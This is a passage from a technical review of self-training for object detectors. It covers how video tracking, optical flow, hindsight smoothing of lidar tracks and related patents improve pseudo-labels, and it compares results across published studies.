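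Jin and colleagues then checked samples by hand. Of 511 isolated face detections, 453 were false alarms, 16 were real faces and 42 were ambiguous. Of 328 isolated pedestrian detections, 244 were false alarms, but nearly a fifth were real people. The flagged misses were correct more often, 94% of the time for faces and 83% for pedestrians, which agrees with the three-frame calculation. Some of the wrongly flagged misses may come from brief occlusions, when the object really was out of sight.

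Such examples are rare, but unlabelled video is plentiful. In a test of dog detection, 15 hours of video (about 1.3 million frames) yielded 2,611 frames that contained both an isolated false alarm and a consistent detection.

The team first retrained the network with the false alarms as explicit negative examples, but this did not improve results. Adding each frame to the training data with only its consistent detections as labels worked better. Detection training treats unlabelled regions as background, so the network learned to reject the false alarms.

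The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. The pedestrian figure is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Pedestrians missed (%) | AP on easy faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.83 | 90.7 |
| Longer training on the same labels | 22.4 | 91.0 |
| All confident detections as labels | Slightly better than original | 82.9 |
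| False alarms removed | 18.78 | 90.9 |
| Missed objects added | 19.44 | 92.1 |
| Both corrections | 18.72 | 92.1 |

Training on confident detections without checking them over time lowered the score on faces to 82.9. Removing the isolated detections reversed the drop, but only adding the missed faces raised the score above what longer training alone achieved.

The method did not always help. With a stronger pedestrian detector, removing false alarms also lowered recall, and adding only the missed pedestrians gave the best result. The new data slightly reduced the accuracy of RetinaNet, a second detector that Jin and colleagues trained on faces. RetinaNet's training loss gives extra weight to examples that the network gets badly wrong, and they suspect that this magnified the effect of the few wrong labels. They also saw no consistent gain on FDDB, a face collection that differs in style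 from both the training photographs and the videos.

### Tracking as a way to adapt

Jin and colleagues used video to improve a detector in the conditions it was trained on. A year later, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Jin's, used video to adapt detectors to new conditions. Besides the pedestrian test on the Berkeley driving videos, they adapted a face detector trained on good-quality web photographs to 86 unlabelled surveillance videos, where faces were small, blurred and often partly hidden. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

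| Pseudo-labels used | Faces | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 15.66 | 15.21 |
| Confident detections only | 17.29 | 26.16 |
| Tracker-only boxes | 11.73 | 26.28 |
| Both | 17.31 | 27.11 |
| Both, with the best soft labels | 20.80 | 28.59 |
| Adversarial adaptation, for comparison | 22.18 | 23.69 |

"Tracker-only" boxes mark objects that the tracker followed through frames where the detector's score fell below the threshold. Training on them alone made the face detector worse than before adaptation. The researchers attribute this partly to missing labels, since a detector trained on frames with only the hard faces labelled learns to treat the easy ones as background. The label counts fit this explanation. Tracker-only boxes made up about 39% of the combined labels for faces but 61% for pedestrians, so the face frames probably had more unlabelled objects.

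For faces, adding tracker boxes to confident detections gained almost nothing, while soft labels raised AP by about 3.5 points. To build the soft labels, the researchers first gave each pseudo-label a score

$$s_i=\begin{cases}d_i & \text{if the box came from the detector}\\ \theta & \text{if it came only from the tracker}\end{cases}$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the detector's confidence and θ is the confidence threshold. They then mixed this score with the hard label *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for every pseudo-labelled object:

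$$\tilde y_i=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)y_i$$

With θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, a detection that scored 0.78 gets a label of 0.85. A face that the detector scored at only 0.32, but the tracker followed, gets 0.65, so this hard example counts for more than its score would suggest but less than an example that is certain to be a face.

Another version, without λ, reverses that order by giving tracker-only boxes a label of 1 and confident detections their own scores as labels. A label equal to the model's own score has no effect on the model at the start of training, so the confident detections hold the network steady while the tracker's boxes change it. This version reached 20.65 on faces and 28.43 on pedestrians, about the same as the other. Most of the gain probably came from softening the labels of confident detections, which both versions do.

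The threshold mattered far more for faces than for pedestrians. These figures use hard labels from both sources:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 17.31 | 15.91 | 14.93 | 15.63 | 11.69 | 16.71 |
| Pedestrians | 27.23 | 27.68 | 27.30 | 27.11 | 25.85 | 27.11 |

With a score threshold of 0.7 or above, the adapted face detector was no better than the source model, and at 0.9 it was clearly worse. The researchers had chosen thresholds of 0.5 for faces and 0.8 for pedestrians after watching five unlabelled videos, so the choice still relied on human judgment. The automatic method instead finds the threshold that gives a target precision, such as 95%, on the labelled source data, then converts it to the new domain by matching the two distributions of scores. This gave thresholds of 0.66 for faces and 0.81 for pedestrians. The conversion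 assumes that a detector trained on the new domain would produce the same distribution of scores there as the source model does on its own data.

The rival method, adversarial adaptation, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the detector's internal features whether an image comes from the old domain or the new one. The detector is trained to make the discriminator fail, which pushes its features to look alike in both domains. This method uses no pseudo-labels. It scored 1.4 points higher than the pseudo-label method on faces, a margin similar to the spread between training runs, and about 5 points lower on pedestrians. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that this is because the surveillance videos used for faces formed one fairly uniform domain, while the driving videos used for pedestrians mixed night, rain, snow and dusk. The adversarial method was also hard to train,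 and its fuller version failed to converge on pedestrians until the team used pseudo-labels to balance the training regions.

The study covered one class at a time and used detectors that are now old. Tracking made a larger difference in later experiments with a newer detector. For *Improving Object Detection Accuracy with Self-Training Based on Bi-Directional Pseudo Label Recovery*, Sajid, Aziz and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on 138,000 labelled images from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and then on unlabelled images from the Berkeley collection. Confident detections alone raised mean AP from 57.8 to 57.9. Recovering lost labels by tracking forwards raised it to 60.1, and tracking in both directions raised it to 60.9. With YouTube footage of city streets, confident detections alone lowered mean AP to 57.3, while tracking in both directions raised it to 60.2.

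One possible reason is that a detector that is already good learns little from confident predictions, whereas RoyChowdhury's detector started at an AP of about 15. Both of Sajid's experiments also started from a score of 57.8, which suggests that they shared a test set, so the gains may not measure accuracy on the new footage.

When Sajid and colleagues pre-trained on only 13,800 Waymo images, using confident detections from the rest of the collection improved performance by 7.7 points, and two-way tracking added another 2.2.

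### Labels carried by optical flow

A system can also move labels between frames without building full tracks. Optical flow estimates how far each pixel has moved from one frame to the next. Shifting a box by the flow inside it gives the object's expected position in the neighbouring frame.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PseudoProp*, used flow to improve pseudo-labels on Cityscapes, a set of short clips from German streets with one hand-labelled frame each. For every unlabelled frame, their method gathers the detector's own boxes and those carried over from up to *k* frames on either side. It multiplies each carried box's confidence by the visual similarity between the old image patch and the new one. It then merges overlapping boxes of the same class and rescales their average confidence *C* by the number of boxes *B* that support it:

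$$C_{\text{new}}=C\cdot\frac{\min(B,\,2k+1)}{2k+1}$$

With *k* = 1 there are three possible sources. If the detector mistakes a billboard for a truck in only one frame, with a confidence of 0.9, the score drops to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. A real truck that the detector misses in the middle frame but finds in the frames on either side still gets two carried boxes. With a similarity of 0.9 for each, its score is 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54.

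The similarity factor deals with occlusion. When a person walks behind a tree, flow places a box on the trunk, and the factor lowers the box's confidence because the trunk does not look like the person. On Cityscapes, the first round of ordinary self-training raised mean AP from 19.0 to 20.8. Propagation with plain merging reached only 21.0, and adding the similarity factor raised that to 21.6. After a second round, the lead over ordinary self-training shrank to 0.4 points. The headline improvement of 7.4% is relative, from 21.5 to 23.1 at the strict IoU threshold of 0.75. That result also used labels carried over from human annotations.

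To check the flow, Hu and colleagues used it to move 2,167 hand-drawn boxes forward one frame and back. The returned boxes had an average IoU of 0.81 with the originals. Some no longer overlapped at all, and nearly half of those were small. Groups of people also caused errors, while boxes around buses and trucks still overlapped well. Raising *k* from 1 to 3 made the box positions more accurate but also added more false labels.

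*SSVOD* (Mahmud, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses flow to check labels as well as move them. Its teacher predicts the objects in a frame from the frame's own features, and again from the features of neighbouring frames, shifted into place by flow. The system keeps a box if these predictions overlap well, and gives it a hard class label if they also agree on the class. Some less consistent predictions supply soft labels.

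On a benchmark of everyday videos, with one labelled frame per video, this raised mean AP from 55.0 to 63.8, compared with 64.7 for full supervision with 15 labelled frames per video. Replacing the flow estimator with a newer one added another 4.6 points, so label quality depends heavily on flow quality. Neither study tested adaptation to a new domain, and a car in a new city doesn't have even one labelled frame per video.

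### Where tracks go wrong

Occlusion is the most common difficulty. A tracker that loses a cyclist behind a van may end the track and start a new one when the cyclist reappears, leaving the hard frames in between without labels. McKee, Shuai and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Object Tracking with Hallucinated and Unlabeled Videos*, rejoin such fragments. They score each possible join by the IoU between the end of one tracklet and the start of the next, plus a bonus that shrinks as the time gap grows:

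$$c=\text{IoU}+\left(1-\frac{t}{\gamma}\right)$$

*t* is the gap and γ is the longest gap allowed. With γ = 20 frames, an overlap of 0.6 after a gap of 5 frames scores 1.35. The method picks the set of joins with the highest total score, allowing each tracklet at most one predecessor and one successor, and repeats until it can make no more joins. It works best in uncrowded scenes. Some joins will still be wrong, so in every training batch the researchers mix the resulting labels with clean examples made by zooming and shifting labelled photographs.

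In a crowd, a tracker can also swap two objects, which is called an identity switch. If two pedestrians swap tracks, their boxes are still correct, so training a detector on them does little harm. The switch causes labeling errors when the system passes information along the track. For example, if a track jumps from a bus to the car behind it, a rule that gives the whole track one class or one size will mislabel every frame after the jump.

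Tracker drift is a slower failure, in which the box slides off the object. It affects trackers that search each frame for the best match to a stored picture of the object, then update the picture from the result. Once the box includes a little background, so does the next picture. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026) guards against this by discarding predictions with a confidence below 0.5 and updating its stored picture only when the match scores above 0.75. Later training also excludes image regions that may contain unlabelled objects.

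Tracking can also multiply a single mistake. At 10 frames a second, a false detection that a tracker follows for five seconds becomes 50 wrong labels, all consistent with each other. A billboard or traffic bollard mistaken for a pedestrian moves through the video as smoothly as a real one, so every check based on persistence supports the false label. Even when the labels are right, a detector learns much less from 50 views of one parked car than from views of 50 different cars. When Qian and colleagues needed labels for every frame of a tracking data set, they avoided such copying by having people add the missing boxes by hand. They allowed no model-generated boxes, so that the labels would not favour any particular tracker.

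### Recent trackers and segmenters

Most of the newer work builds on SAM 2, a general-purpose model from Meta that follows an object through a video once the object is marked with a box, a point or an outline in one frame. It traces the object's exact shape and uses a memory of earlier frames instead of a motion formula. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) uses SAM 2 to copy the labels from one hand-labelled frame to the ten frames after it and, by running the video in reverse, to the ten before it, which gives 21 labelled frames.

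A deployed system has no hand-labelled frame, so a detector has to supply the tracker's starting point. *SAM2Auto* (2025) combines automatic detection with memory-based tracking to label video without any human input. It lists detection quality as one area that still needs improvement, and a better tracker cannot help with an object that the detector never finds. Stronger trackers also lose objects. *SPOC* (2025) had to rerun the detector every two seconds when pseudo-labelling video, to pick up objects that the tracker had dropped.

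SAM 2 also tends to label too much. *VVitCutLER* (2026) compared its labels with those from a smaller decoder trained for the task. On DAVIS, a set of short videos, SAM 2 found more of the objects, with an average recall of 42.9 against 36.1, but its average precision was lower, at 8.9 against 12.5. On a larger collection, its average precision was also lower, at 21.1 against 26.9. The paper concludes that higher precision is worth more for training than slightly higher recall. Whether this holds in driving depends on how the system treats unlabelled regions.

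Several methods therefore check a segmenter against a motion prediction. *PS-MOT* (2026), which turns single marked points into boxes, uses the object's predicted box to limit where the segmenter may look. It then scores the result by

$$S=S_{\text{sam}}\,(\alpha\cdot\text{IoU}+\beta)$$

where *S*<sub>sam</sub> is the segmenter's own confidence, and the IoU is between its box and the predicted one. With α and β both set to 0.5 for illustration, a segmentation with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.81 if the IoU is 0.8 but only 0.50 if it is 0.1. A mask that suddenly spreads from a pedestrian to the wall behind loses nearly half its weight, however confident the segmenter is.

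*Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (Aydemir, Güney and Xie, 2026) replaces such formulas with a separate learned model, the verifier. Several trackers follow individual points, and the verifier picks the most reliable prediction in each frame. Training on the selected paths gave better results than earlier self-training methods and needed less video.

*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of motion as an outside check. They train a general image network, which engineers can build into a detector, on 7,163 hours of driving and web video. Their system first groups neighbouring pixels that move together and treats each group as an object, keeping only the 195 million frames with reliable flow. A model trained on those groups then proposes object outlines in all the videos, including frames where the motion was too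 patchy to give a complete shape. The system accepts an outline only if at least 40% of its boundary lies on edges in the flow and no more than 5% of its interior does. The model's confidence does not decide which outlines are accepted. This second stage raises the number of labelled frames to 421 million.

A controlled experiment separated the effect of the new labels from that of longer training. A small network's average relative error in estimating distances was 0.0509 after the first stage and 0.0512 after 50% more training on the same labels. Slightly less extra training on the new, checked labels reduced the error to 0.0498, only about 2% lower than after the first stage. For 3D object detection with the largest network, the whole second stage raised a combined accuracy score only from 56.80 to 56.92.

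Li and colleagues acknowledge that small objects, heavily hidden objects and objects that move much like their surroundings are less likely to get a label, and that the second stage may inherit this bias from the first. A car at 75 metres is small, and its apparent motion differs little from that of the road around it, so motion checks are weakest for distant objects, where the detector's output most needs correcting.

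## Labelling earlier frames from a later, clearer view

A car at 75 metres is too far away for a motion check, but a few seconds later the detector may recognise it confidently. Hindsight labelling uses the later view to label the earlier frames.

Suppose the oncoming car approaches at 15 metres per second and the lidar scans ten times a second. At 20 metres, the detector returns a box with a score of 0.95. About 3.7 seconds, or 37 scans, earlier, the car was 75 metres away and the detector returned nothing. A system that kept the recording can follow the car's track back from the confident box and place a box around the few points at 75 metres. The detector could not have produced that label, which is for the kind of input it gets wrong.

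This only works on recorded data, because the later scans do not exist when the other car is 75 metres away. The vehicle has to store its scans as well as its detections, since training pairs each label with the points the sensor returned at that moment. It also has to record its own position and heading, so that the system can convert each detection into fixed ground coordinates, work out the other car's path, and convert the earlier positions back into the sensor's view at the time.

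Yurong You and colleagues found that a detector trained on Argoverse, a set of American driving recordings, scored less than half as well on distant cars in Germany as one trained there. They built a system that uses later, clearer views of a car to label it in earlier lidar scans. They call this "dreaming" because the system replays recordings of a car's drives while it is parked. A Kalman filter first tracks other cars forwards through the recording, assuming that each keeps a constant speed and heading. It starts a track after three matched detections and ends it after three scans without a match. The system then smooths each track, corrects the car's size, fills gaps, and extends the track at both ends.

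### Smoothing the track

When the filter runs forwards, it uses only past scans, so its estimates are poorest at the start of a track, when an oncoming car is still far away. The filter in You et al. begins every track with a typical speed error of about 2.2 m/s, which later detections reduce. Two positions taken two seconds apart, each accurate to 0.32 metres (the assumed value for normal detections), fix a constant speed to within about 0.22 m/s.

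A Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother carries that knowledge back to the early scans. It starts at the last scan, *N*, and works towards the first, correcting the estimate at each scan *k*:

$$\hat x_{k|N}=\hat x_{k|k}+C_k\left(\hat x_{k+1|N}-\hat x_{k+1|k}\right)$$

$$C_k=P_{k|k}\,F_k^{\top}\,P_{k+1|k}^{-1}$$

The number after the bar is the last scan used in an estimate. x̂<sub>k|k</sub> is the filter's original estimate for scan *k*, x̂<sub>k+1|k</sub> is its prediction for the next scan, and x̂<sub>k+1|N</sub> is the final estimate for that next scan, based on the whole recording. The bracket is the difference between the final estimate and the prediction. The gain *C*<sub>k</sub> sets how much of this difference to add to the estimate at scan *k*. It depends on the motion model *F*<sub>k</sub> and the uncertainties *P*, and it is large when the estimate at scan *k* was uncertain and the car's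 motion between scans is predictable.

The car from the Kalman filter example shows the size of the effect. There, the filter's prediction for the next scan turned out to be wrong by −0.3 metres and −0.4 m/s. With the variances in that example, the gains for correcting the earlier position of 40.0 metres are 0.96 for the position error and −0.096 for the velocity error:

$$40.0+0.96\,(-0.3)-0.096\,(-0.4)\approx 39.75$$

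One later scan has moved the earlier position by 25 centimetres and halved its variance from 0.25 to 0.125. In a full track, the smoother repeats this step at every scan, so the detections at 20 metres influence every earlier position.

### One size for the whole track

A car's length and width stay the same as it approaches, but the sizes of the detector's boxes often change, because a few points on a bumper give little information about the car's length. You et al. average the sizes of the three most confident detections in a track and apply the result to every box in it. If the three best views of a car measure 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 metres, a distant box of 3.6 metres is lengthened to 4.5. This requires measuring objects in 3D, because a car's box in a camera image shrinks with distance.

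Averaging removes random errors but not an error that all three detections share. A detector that learned the size of American cars will tend to draw boxes that are too large for German cars, even at close range, so the averaged size will also be too large. The results within 30 metres, at an IoU of 0.7, fit this explanation. Playback raised AP from 72.6 to 77.6, while rescaling the original training data to the size of the average German car raised it to 83.8. The two together reached 87.0, close to the 89.0 of a detector trained on KITTI's own labels. An operator could get the average size needed for rescaling from statistics on local cars.

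### Filling gaps and extending the ends

If the detector misses a car in the middle of a track, the system inserts the car's smoothed position as a label. Because this position is interpolated, the detections before and after the gap limit its error.

Extrapolation continues a track past its first or last detection, which is how labels reach 75 metres. It works one scan at a time:

1. The motion model predicts the car's box in the neighbouring scan.

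2. The detector searches an area of 3 square metres around that prediction and returns candidate boxes, including ones with very low scores.

3. The system picks the candidate that overlaps the prediction most and treats it as a new measurement. The filter gives it less weight than a normal detection, with an assumed position variance of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

4. After three scans in a row without a candidate, the extrapolation stops.

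Step 2 relies mainly on a known position, rather than the confidence score, to decide which boxes to accept. For PointRCNN, the main detector in the study, You and colleagues set the cut-off at a raw score of −25. If that score is a logit, as its negative value suggests, a sigmoid turns it into about one in 70 billion, so the cut-off excludes almost nothing. Accepting such boxes across a whole scan would fill the training set with false labels, but accepting them only within a search area of 3 square metres is much safer. If 40 false boxes were scattered at random over 6,400 square metres, the chance of one landing in the search area would be about 2%. In practice, false boxes gather on bushes, walls and other parked cars, so the true risk is higher.

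To check the labels, You and colleagues compared them with KITTI's human annotations, which the system never used. Between 50 and 80 metres, the AP of the labels rose from 23.9 to 29.5 at an IoU of 0.5. Within 30 metres it stayed at 80.5, because the original detections were already good there.

### How much playback adds

The table shows bird's-eye-view AP for cars on KITTI recordings that the system had not adapted to. Plain self-training here means retraining on every detection that scored above 0.8.

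| Method | 30 to 50 m, IoU 0.7 | 50 to 80 m, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model from Argoverse | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Source model plus tracking, past scans only | 38.2 | 18.3 |
| Source model plus tracking, whole recording | 43.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain self-training | 44.2 | 28.2 |
| Self-training with playback | 49.9 | 30.1 |
| Trained on KITTI's human labels | 70.3 | 40.4 |

For distant cars, plain self-training closed 46% of the gap between the source model and the detector trained on human labels. Adding playback raised that to 54%, so most of the gain came from confident detections alone. In the middle range, where boxes had to fit more tightly, plain self-training added 8.4 points and playback another 5.7.

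You and colleagues then added the four operations one by one:

| Pseudo-labels used | 30 to 50 m, IoU 0.7 | 50 to 80 m, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident detections only | 44.2 | 28.2 |
| With smoothing | 45.2 | 28.3 |
| With size correction as well | 50.8 | 28.3 |
| With interpolation as well | 50.4 | 28.1 |
| With extrapolation as well | 50.4 | 31.0 |

Size correction produced nearly all of the gain in the middle range, and extrapolation produced all of it at long range. Interpolation made no clear difference at either range. The complete method scored 31.0 here but 30.1 in the main comparison, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. Its long-range advantage over plain self-training was 1.9 points in one test and 2.8 in the other, so the advantage is real, but its size is hard to estimate precisely from this one pair of data sets.

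The team's separate test within KITTI makes the case for playback stronger. Plain self-training did not improve AP for distant cars, which went from 36.2 to 35.9, while playback raised it to 41.4. The detector probably had little to learn from boxes it was already sure of, because the sensors were the same and the cars were from the same country. Only the extended tracks contained cars that it was missing. The result calls for some caution because the team had so little data that it adapted the detector to the same recordings it tested on, although without using their labels.

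PIXOR, a detector with a different design, gave a similar result when adapted from Argoverse to KITTI. Its AP for distant cars fell from 12.9 to 12.2 with plain self-training but rose to 20.2 with playback. Combining playback with size rescaling raised it to 22.2, slightly above the 21.4 of a PIXOR trained on KITTI's own human labels.

Yurong You and colleagues tuned the method on Argoverse and KITTI, then kept the same settings for every other pairing of five data sets. For distant cars, playback beat plain self-training in all 16 pairings whose new domain was not nuScenes, including the original pairing. The margin ranged from 0.1 to 7.6 points and averaged 3.9, on top of an average gain of 6.7 from plain self-training. The differences were much smaller over all distances combined, because most cars are near. In example scenes, both methods produced somewhat more false boxes than the source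 model.

The nuScenes results look very different, but they are weak evidence about either method. The Argoverse detector scored 0.6 on distant nuScenes cars before adaptation, 9.1 after plain self-training and 3.0 after playback, while a detector trained on nuScenes' own labels scored only 3.5. The metric is probably the cause of these odd scores. KITTI's older version of AP averages precision at 11 levels of recall, starting from zero. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) points out that one correct box can then produce a score of 1/11, or 9.1, for an entire data set. If one false box ranks above it, the score is 4.5, and with two false boxes above it, 3.0. These exact values recur in the nuScenes results. The data set's 32-beam lidar returns so few points from distant cars that a single box may have determined some of the scores.

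### Why the retrained detector beat the tracker

The retrained detector scored 30.1 on distant cars, using one scan at a time. The source model plus a tracker with access to the whole recording scored only 18.9 on the same test frames, even though this combination had produced the training labels. The retrained detector could outperform its labels because it and the tracker are limited in different ways.

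The tracker can only extend tracks that begin with detections from the unadapted model, so it may never have a track for a car that stays 60 metres ahead for a whole drive. You et al. note that retraining adapts the network's internal features to the new domain as well as its final predictions. From the cars that did come close, the detector can learn what a distant car looks like to the new sensor, and then recognise distant cars that no track ever reached.

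Label errors also do less harm in training than in a direct comparison. If some extrapolated boxes are half a metre too far forward and others half a metre too far back, each has a lower IoU, but a network trained on thousands of them tends to learn the position in between. This averaging doesn't correct errors that are always in the same direction, such as the oversized cars.

The 11-point difference probably overstates the effect. The improved labels scored 29.5 on the training recordings, while the tracker scored 18.9 on the test frames, so the two sets of frames evidently differ in difficulty or in how well tracking works on them.

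### Waiting for enough confident views

You et al. relied on one detector whose scores remained informative in the new domain. Tsai, Berrio et al. (2023), in *MS3D++*, dealt with a harder case, in which accurate boxes in the new domain often scored as low as 0.3. In their first round, real pedestrians and poles that the detectors mistook for pedestrians both typically scored between 0.3 and 0.6, so no threshold could separate them.

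Their system follows every candidate with a low threshold but withholds the whole track from training at first. It releases the track only if enough of its detections were confident:

$$\#\{\,i : s_i > s_{\text{pos}}\,\}\;\ge\;N_{\text{pos}}$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> are the scores along the track, *s*<sub>pos</sub> is the minimum score that counts as confident, and *N*<sub>pos</sub> is the number of confident detections a track needs to qualify. If *s*<sub>pos</sub> is 0.7 and *N*<sub>pos</sub> is 3, an approaching car that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9 qualifies, and all six frames receive labels. A pole that scores between 0.3 and 0.6 for ten seconds does not qualify. A plain threshold of 0.7 would have labelled only the three easiest views of the car, while a threshold of 0.2 would have labelled the pole as well.

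Tsai and colleagues found the rule most useful for parked vehicles and for pedestrians, and their system treats the two in opposite ways. For vehicles, it favours those that stand still. The recording vehicle usually passes close to a parked car, which gives several confident views. Because the car never moves, one box fits every frame, so the system can combine the boxes from many frames into a single estimate without a motion model. It identifies parked cars by checking the distance between a track's start and end and how much the box moves in between. A separate tracker with a strict overlap requirement keeps badly placed boxes from making a parked car appear to move.

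The team argues that a detector trained mostly on parked cars should also recognise moving ones, because they have the same shape. This is only partly true in their input, which overlays several scans. On Waymo's data the overlay spans 0.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s moves 4.5 metres, smearing its shape. The system does keep some moving vehicles, but only those detected with higher confidence.

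For pedestrians, the first round uses only moving tracks, which excludes poles. After a few rounds of retraining, the scores separate people from poles well enough for the system to label standing pedestrians too.

The table shows the results on Waymo recordings, with vehicles scored at an IoU of 0.7 and pedestrians at 0.5. ST3D is an earlier self-training method in which a single detector learns from its own confident boxes, without tracking.

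| Labels used for training | Vehicles, from above | Vehicles, full 3D | Pedestrians, from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft's only (source model) | 58.3 | 45.0 | 41.5 |
| ST3D | 57.4 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| MS3D++ | 70.6 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| Waymo's human labels | 75.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |

The MS3D++ vehicle detector closed 73% of the gap to human labels when measured from above, but only 48% in full 3D, because a few points on a distant car give little evidence of its height. A box can even contain more ground points than car points.

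Besides using hindsight, Tsai and colleagues combined detectors trained on two other data sets, Lyft and nuScenes, and ran each with different numbers of overlaid scans and on altered copies of the input. Before any tracking, these variations raised one detector's recall within 30 metres from 77% to 82%, with no loss of precision. The team also trained on the 190 Waymo scenes with the most vehicles and pedestrians. They suggest that an operator without labels could get a similar mix by deliberately recording car parks and crowded areas. The human-label comparison used the same amount of data and the same training settings, so it is a fair test of the labels, though not of the best detector that people could build for Waymo.

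ST3D's small loss on vehicles also depends on the set-up. With single scans, it raised a Waymo-trained detector's score on nuScenes from 32.1 to 35.9. Tsai and colleagues attribute its failure with overlaid scans to the smears that moving objects leave, which differ between data sets and lead to badly placed boxes. On Lyft, MS3D++ scored 77.0, compared with 72.1 for the source model and 86.9 with human labels. But Lyft's annotators left many parked cars unlabelled, and a detector that finds those cars loses points, so the true gap is unclear.

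*Sample, Crop, Track* uses no confident detector and starts with only the expected sizes of a pedestrian, a cyclist and a vehicle. For each candidate position in a lidar scan, it cuts out the points that would fit each size, follows them into later frames with optical flow, and fits a box in every frame. It accepts the candidate as a label if the boxes move and keep a stable size. Later frames can therefore reveal a solid moving object even when no single frame is convincing. On a small KITTI test, the resulting detector reached an accuracy of 0.77 for vehicles as seen from above, at an IoU of 0.5, but only 0.04 for pedestrians. A walking person's arms and legs move separately, which makes the points hard to group, and KITTI contains few pedestrians to learn from.

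### Where extrapolation fails

Running a track backwards assumes that the car moved in the past as it did when the sensor had a clear view of it. If the oncoming car had been braking gently, at 1 m/s², a constant-speed calculation from 20 metres would misplace it by 6.8 metres at the scan 3.7 seconds earlier. This is more than the car's length, so the label would cover empty road. Errors in heading also grow with distance. If the recording vehicle stands still and the other car covers the whole 55 metres, an error of two degrees shifts the box sideways by 1.9 metres, about the width of a car.

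The step-by-step search in You and colleagues' method limits both errors, because each candidate the detector finds corrects the path before the next prediction. This works less well as the car gets further away, because candidates become scarce and less accurate, and the low cut-off allows a track to jump to a neighbouring car or a bush.

Tsai and colleagues list turns, occlusions and lane changes at long range as the cases where extrapolated tracks stray furthest. Turns cause errors even when the system gets the car's position right. If a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has just turned a corner, a box with the correct centre but the car's later heading, 90 degrees off, has an IoU of only 0.25. Seen from above, a pedestrian's box is nearly square, and a square box keeps an IoU of at least 0.7 at any rotation. The team therefore accepts moving pedestrians as labels more readily than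 moving vehicles.

A correct label can also be a bad training example if the car is occluded. The smoother may give the exact position of a car behind a lorry, but the sensor received nothing from it, so a detector trained on that frame learns to draw boxes where there is no evidence. Tsai and colleagues therefore delete every label whose box contains no lidar points. This filter keeps boxes with only one or two points, which may be little better for training.

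Labelling earlier frames this way also requires a clear view later on. A car that turns off at 60 metres never comes close enough for a confident detection, so it gets no label in any frame. Training then treats the car as background unless that region is excluded. The labels will cover traffic on the vehicle's own road better than traffic on side roads, and the detector may remain weak on distant cars that cross its path.

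### Industrial versions

Companies that collect recordings from many vehicles can run hindsight labelling on their own servers, without the limits of a car's computer. Researchers at Waymo published such an "offboard" labelling system in 2021. According to You and colleagues, the system uses a standard tracker to group a detector's boxes across a whole recording, then uses the boxes to improve one another. They say that Waymo's system, unlike theirs, does not extend tracks beyond the detections, and that it aims to produce good labels, whereas their method goes on to retrain the detector.

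Tesla has patented related methods for cameras, but the patents do not establish that its cars or servers use them.

*Generating Ground Truth for Machine Learning from Time Series Elements* (Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues, 2021, US patent 10,997,461) uses lane lines as its main example. In a single image, the far end of a lane line is blurred or hidden behind a bend or the crest of a hill. As the car drives on, each stretch of the line passes close to the camera. The system takes the most accurate stretch from each image over, say, 30 seconds, which at 90 km/h covers 750 metres of road. It joins the stretches into one 3D curve and attaches the curve as a label to a single image, such as the first. A network trained on many such pairs learns to predict the full course of a lane from one image, including the parts that are blurred or hidden.

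A lane line, like a parked car, stays still, so the method needs no model of how other objects move. It does need an accurate record of how the car carrying the sensors moved. If the recorded heading is wrong by half a degree, a point on the line 100 metres away shifts sideways by almost 90 centimetres, about a quarter of the width of a typical lane.

A later patent in the same family, Tesla's *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, describes how the system could choose between frames. If its certainty about part of a line in an image is below a threshold, the system leaves that part unlabelled and fills it in from another frame, usually a later one. The recording can run longer at low speed to cover enough road.

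The same document extends the idea from positions to events. A network predicts whether a car in the next lane will cut in. The system then uses later images to determine whether it did, and labels one of the early images with the outcome. If the prediction was wrong or could have been better, the example goes into a retraining set. This selects examples by the model's actual mistakes, which a confidence threshold cannot do, but the system must still detect the other car correctly to know what happened.

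Tesla's newest patent in this area, US 12,807,177, dates from 24 November 2026, more than four years after the company filed for it. It covers vehicles that rely on cameras alone. According to the claim reproduced in Nebula's *Tesla patents method to improve car camera training data using later images*, a service receives images from two moments of a drive and obtains labels for the later ones. It uses these to fill in an "indeterminate value" in the earlier labels, and stores both sets. This could help with a pair of headlights at night, where the distance to the car may be uncertain in one image and clear a few seconds later.

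The idea was no longer new by then. Prosecution Insights' *Vision-Based System Training with Simulated Content*, a copy of the patent office's file, shows that the examiner at first rejected the claim as obvious. The examiner thought an earlier Tesla application, with much the same text on lane lines, disclosed everything except storing the labels for both moments, and that another inventor's application disclosed that step. The claim the examiner discussed did not mention indeterminate values, so Tesla probably added that condition to obtain the patent.

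## Labels from other sensors, physical experience and larger models

Hindsight labelling can't correct an error that the detector also makes at close range, such as drawing every car's bounding box too large. Correcting it takes evidence from a source that makes different mistakes, such as another sensor, the robot's contact with the ground, or a larger neural network.

### Why the errors must differ

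Suppose two labellers each decide whether 1,000 candidate objects are pedestrians. Each is right 900 times, and the system keeps only the labels on which they agree. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, 80 of each labeller's 100 errors are on the same objects.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
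| Disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

When two labellers make mostly the same errors, the labels they agree on are nearly seven times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. One labeller alone would be wrong 10% of the time, so the second adds very little.

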